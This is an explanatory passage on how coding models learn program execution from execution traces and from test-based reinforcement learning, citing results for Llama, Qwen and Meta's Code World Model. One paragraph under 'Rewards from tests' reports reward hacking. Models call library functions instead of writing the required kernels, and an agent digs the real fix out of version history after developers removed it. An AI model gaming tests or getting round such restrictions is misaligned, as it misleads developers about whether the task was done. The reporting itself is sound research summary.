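An agent's success at finding and fixing faults in real software is weak evidence about what it learned in pretraining. The agent can guess where a fault is, test the guess and drop it if the program behaves correctly, so it may need only a rough sense of where a fault could be. Silva and colleagues also note that developers train modern code models further with execution traces and with feedback from compilers and tests, particularly during reinforcement learning. A model might learn to recognise faults mainly from this later training. Testing a base model and its fully trained version on correct and faulty programs for the same problems, without letting either run them, would show how much of the ability came from pretraining.

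## Models trained on the results of running code

Developers can run the programs in a corpus, record what happens and add these records, called execution traces, to the training text. This helps test how much models learn from code alone. If a model has already learned from source files how programs execute, training it on traces should help little. A large improvement is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from practice with a format or with working step by step.

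### A trace as training text

Here is a three-line function with a bug:

```python
def average(a, b):
    total = a + b
    return total // 2
```

In Python, `//` divides and rounds down to a whole number, so `average(3, 4)` returns 3 instead of 3.5. A trace of this call, in a format close to one that Meta uses, looks like this:

```
call    {"a": 3, "b": 4}                  def average(a, b):
line    {"a": .., "b": ..}                total = a + b
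line    {"a": .., "b": .., "total": 7}    return total // 2
return  3                                 return total // 2
```

Each of the first three rows gives the variables just before a line runs, followed by the line itself. The last row gives the returned value. Two dots stand for a value that hasn't changed. In the real format, special tokens separate the parts. A training example contains the source code and then the trace, and the objective is still next-token prediction. A model can easily copy much of the trace from the source, but it can reliably predict the 7 and the final 3 only by working out what the code does.

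The bug does no harm here, because the trace accurately records what `//` did. When Meta's researchers traced machine-written solutions to programming contest problems, they deliberately kept a balance of correct and incorrect ones.

### What traces added to Llama and Qwen

Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, traced about 300,000 Python functions, with an average of six inputs each, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the results. They then measured how often the model predicted a complete program state correctly on the short functions in CRUXEval, the output prediction benchmark. These are the percentages for the original model, which received only a prompt, and for the fine-tuned versions:

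| What the model had to predict | Prompted | Trained on traces |
|---|---|---|
| state after the next line | 10.6 | 96.3 |
| state after the next bytecode instruction | 2.8 | 98.8 |
| state one to ten lines ahead | 1.8 | 79.0 |
| every state in turn, in one continuous record | not tested | 86.4 |

(Bytecode is the sequence of simpler instructions into which Python translates source code.)

The 10.6% greatly understates what Llama had learned before the training. A state counted as right only if Llama gave the next line, the value of every variable and the number of passes through each loop, all in an unfamiliar format. It got the next line right 53.8% of the time and the variables 26.9% of the time. In the bytecode version it got the variables right 80.4% of the time but got only 2.8% of complete states right, because it could rarely describe the stack, where Python keeps values during a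 calculation.

Asking only for a function's return value removes most of the format problem. The original Llama scored 37.8% on that task. Fine-tuning on inputs and outputs without intermediate states raised the score to 49.3%, and fine-tuning on complete traces raised it to between 78.7% and 79.7%. Practice at the task therefore seems to account for about 12 points, and traces for about 30 more. But some of those 30 points must come from writing out intermediate states before answering, since the trace-trained models wrote around 11 lines of them first and the others answered immediately.

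Another experiment by Armengol-Estapé and colleagues suggests that the traces mainly taught Llama to execute code in writing, one step at a time. They mixed traces into ordinary fine-tuning data for coding, as a tenth of the total, and tested the model without having it write a trace. Its score on CRUXEval outputs rose only from 36.4% to 38.8%, and its scores for writing code hardly changed. When it did write out the steps, Llama could continue for a very long time if its context held only the current state. On one input to a program that counts in binary, it made 14,055 correct predictions in a row.

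A trace can also be written as ordinary prose, which is more familiar to a language model. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, had a larger model rewrite recorded traces as explanations, then discarded any explanation that ended in the wrong output. With about 80 million of these explanations in the fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B's score on CRUXEval rose from 48.5% to 75.5%, and a 3-billion-parameter version rose from 37.5% to 68.0%. The versions trained without traces had also trained on written-out reasoning about mathematics and code, so neither an unfamiliar format nor a lack of practice at reasoning explains the gap well. This is better evidence that the models had more to learn about execution, although some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge.

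Showing a model traces may not be enough. In *Do Code Semantics Help?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters to repair faulty programs, with or without a trace in the prompt. DeepSeek-Coder then predicted 56.6% of CRUXEval outputs when trained without traces, and between 54.2% and 58.1% when trained with them, depending on the trace format. Because the trace was in the prompt rather than the answer, a model could use the recorded values without learning to predict them, which probably explains why the result differs so much from the others.

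### Meta's Code World Model

*CWM* (2025), a report by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, describes trace training on a much larger scale. The Code World Model has 32 billion parameters. After general pretraining on 8 trillion tokens, its developers trained it on 5 trillion more, 30% of which were execution traces or recordings of coding agents at work. The traces came from over 120 million Python functions, along with contest solutions and the unit tests of real projects. The model correctly predicted 94% of CRUXEval's outputs when it reasoned in words and 88% when it wrote out the trace. Reasoning in words took 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497 for writing out the trace.

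To measure what each kind of data contributed, the developers trained several 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in the last trillion of their 7 trillion tokens. They tested output prediction and, after some fine-tuning, the share of real software issues that each model could fix in SWE-bench Verified:

| Data added in the last trillion tokens | CRUXEval outputs | Software issues fixed |
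|---|---|---|
| none of the three | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| pull requests | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| pull requests, traces and agent recordings | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Training on traces raised output prediction by 29 points. By this test, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion tokens of ordinary text and code had learned much less about execution than it could. The same traces did not improve its ability to fix software. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues had also found little benefit for writing code. Fixing an issue involves finding the right file and understanding what the person who reported it wants, and a record of variable values doesn't help with either.

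In one test, training on execution traces gave no visible advantage, even though the question was about execution. Meta's team asked models whether 230 short Python programs would ever finish. With reasoning, the Code World Model and Qwen3-32B, which was not trained on Meta's traces, both got about 94% right. Without reasoning, neither did better than always answering that the program finishes, which scores 50%. Reasoning made a bigger difference here than Meta's traces did, though Qwen3's developers may have used traces of their own.

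### Where the simulated runs go wrong

Even a model trained on a vast number of traces makes errors that no interpreter would make. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined the errors of Meta's model. On CRUXEval, text values accounted for 73% of its wrong answers but only 46% of all outputs. To find out why, Rahmani tested the model on simple functions nested inside one another. The model got all 70 programs right when they combined five functions on non-text data such as numbers and lists. With text, it got 75% right for two functions and 25% for five. It got single text functions right about 95% of the time, so if its errors were independent, it would have got about 79% right for five.

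Rahmani attributes this to how a model receives text. For example, the characters `-.` are a single token on their own, but in `a-.-.b` they merge with their neighbours into different tokens, so a model that has to split the text at `-.` can't find that token. The explanation is plausible, but rewriting the failed programs to expose hidden values and handle some text one character at a time recovered only 3 to 5 points. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues found similar mistakes in Llama, which had trouble with positions in a text and with some of Python's built-in text functions.

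Long runs cause other failures. Some traces reach the token limit before the program ends. In programs that repeatedly shuffle five variables, accuracy collapsed after 64 steps because the model lost its place and wrote the wrong next command. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, the model could still work out what the commands did, and 90% of its final states were correct after 128 steps.

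Programmers usually use a debugger instead of following a run line by line. A debugger runs a program up to a chosen line, called a breakpoint, and shows the variables there. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate one. The model receives the source code, the current state and a command such as "go to this line" or "skip over this function call", and predicts the resulting state. A fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter version was right more than 90% of the time for each main command. It can also work backwards, suggesting an earlier state that could have led to the current one, though many different inputs can produce the same output.

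Beck and colleagues trained a second model, with only 1.8 billion parameters, from scratch on 150 billion tokens. It correctly predicted 57.7% of CRUXEval's outputs, compared with the 37.8% that Armengol-Estapé and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B without trace training. The tests differed in their details, but the gap suggests that a small model can learn execution far more efficiently from traces than from ordinary code.

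### Rewards from tests

The trace of `average(3, 4)` shows that the function returned 3, but not that the author wanted 3.5. Tests can supply that information, and reinforcement learning uses it to train the model. The model writes several programs for the same task, software runs each one against the tests, and training makes the programs that passed more likely and the others less likely.

In the `sum_to` example, a model might write the correct loop 70% of the time and the buggy one 30% of the time, because each appeared that often in its training corpus. Suppose it makes ten attempts, and the test is `sum_to(4) == 10`. The seven correct programs score 1 and the three buggy ones score 0, for an average of 0.7. In a common method, training makes each attempt more or less likely according to how far its score is above or below the average, so the correct programs get +0.3 and the buggy ones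 −0.7. Repeating this moves the model towards writing the correct loop every time, whereas next-token prediction would have kept it at 70%.

Reinforcement learning rewards the intended behaviour only as far as the tests check for it. If the only test is `sum_to(0) == 0`, all ten programs pass and get the same reward, so the bug stays as common as before. If someone generated the test from the faulty code and it requires `sum_to(4) == 6`, the model will learn the bug.

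Developers usually reward a model only when its program passes every test. The Code World Model, for example, received +1 for a contest solution that passed all of them within the time and memory limits and −1 otherwise. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that rewarding the share of tests passed does not consistently improve the final model. One reason may be that partial credit can push the model toward incorrect programs. For example, a `sum_to` that always returns 0 would receive credit for passing the test for 0.

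Models also find ways to pass tests without doing the task. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that were required to write their own kernels (small programs for graphics chips) but called ready-made library functions instead. The tests checked only the results, so these programs passed. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent that learned to search a project's version history for the real fix, even after the developers had deleted later commits and links to online copies. Training also doesn't reward requirements that nobody tests. *RLPF* (2026) notes that after training on correctness alone, many of the programs that pass are still slow.

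A program verifier is a stricter source of reward than tests because it tries to prove that a program meets a formal specification for every input. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), training with a verifier raised a model's score on DafnyBench, a set of verification problems, from 66.1% to 93.5%. The model also improved on three sets of problems it had not trained on. However, somebody still has to write the specification of what the program should do.

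### New knowledge or better use of old knowledge

A reward can reinforce only what a model already writes at least occasionally, so reinforcement learning may teach no new semantics and only make the model use what it learned in pretraining more often. Researchers often test this by giving the original and trained models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the original model solves a problem 5% of the time and the trained one 60% of the time, the trained model looks far better when each gets one attempt. With 100 attempts, the original has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once, because it could already produce a solution before the additional training.

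*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports a pattern of this kind in mathematics and programming. The original models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used, and training often narrowed the range of problems they could solve. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), rewarding only correct solutions raised the share of software issues that a model fixed from 35.2% to 39.6% with one attempt, and from 51.1% to 56.7% with eight. The trained model's lead did not shrink with more attempts, though eight are too few to show what the original model could reach.

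The Code World Model's scores before and after reinforcement learning bear more directly on execution. None of its rewards was for predicting outputs, only for software tasks, contest problems and mathematics. These are its CRUXEval scores:

| How the model answered | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| directly | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| by writing out the trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| by reasoning in words | 83.3% | 94.3% |

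Only the score for reasoning in words improved, so the model seems to have become better at applying rules of Python it already knew. If the training had taught it new rules, the other two scores would probably have risen too.

Rewarding a model for predicting a program's output correctly can replace much of the trace data. Maimon and colleagues did this with contest programs, telling the model only whether its final answer was right. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 75.7% without any trace training and 79.7% when it had learned from traces first. The 3-billion-parameter model depended more on traces, reaching 57.1% without them and 66.4% with them. To improve this much from right-or-wrong feedback, the models must already have been producing some correct reasoning about what programs do.

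Rewarding a model for its final answer also rewards some faulty reasoning, since two errors can cancel out. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepCodeReasoner*, inserted `print` statements into programs and rewarded the model for each intermediate value it predicted correctly. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 91.1% on CRUXEval, compared with 86.0% for an earlier model of the same size that was rewarded for final answers. The two models' training also differed in other ways.

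An experiment with invented functions on text most clearly separates what a model learns from next-token prediction from what it learns through reinforcement learning. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues first used next-token prediction to teach a model what each function does, then used reinforcement learning to train it to predict outputs. Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to handle one function inside another, but training on simple combinations did, and the skill carried over to more complex ones. This is a new skill, as Yuan and colleagues say, but the model built it from meanings it had learned earlier. They also suspect that the many-attempts test hides such gains when the original model already does well on the problems.

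Reinforcement learning can also improve how well models judge programs. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, rewarded a model for deciding whether existing contest solutions were correct, before training it to write its own. They used about 160,000 solutions that tests had already sorted into correct and incorrect. At first the model accepted 96% of the correct solutions, but only 78% of the solutions it accepted were correct. Training raised that share to 89%. The model used about 10,000 tokens to judge each solution, following the code and looking for inputs that would break it. This practice also helped it write code afterwards. Accuracy on new contest problems levelled off at about 33% without the practice, but reached about 38% with it for a similar amount of reasoning, and kept rising when the researchers allowed longer answers.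 A finished assistant's skill at spotting faults in programs may therefore come in large part from this kind of training.

### What leading models can no longer show

Bender and Koller's Java test excluded every record of what programs output, but the makers of today's coding models have no reason to accept that restriction. The Qwen report argues that most coding tasks suit training with rewards from running the code, and describes such training in several programming languages. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) extends trace data well beyond Python, with 1.3 million pairs of programs and execution traces in 14 languages. The paper's reason is that next-token prediction on ordinary code gives only a sparse signal about semantics.

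A leading model that predicts outputs almost perfectly has thus learned from both the form of code and the results of running it, so its score isn't evidence that form alone was enough. The models trained without traces in Meta's comparison are more informative. They predicted about 45% of CRUXEval's outputs correctly, and blind guesses at exact return values would almost never be right, so they had learned a good deal about execution from ordinary training data. But that data also included some results of running code, because public code and web pages contain tests, printed results and error messages.
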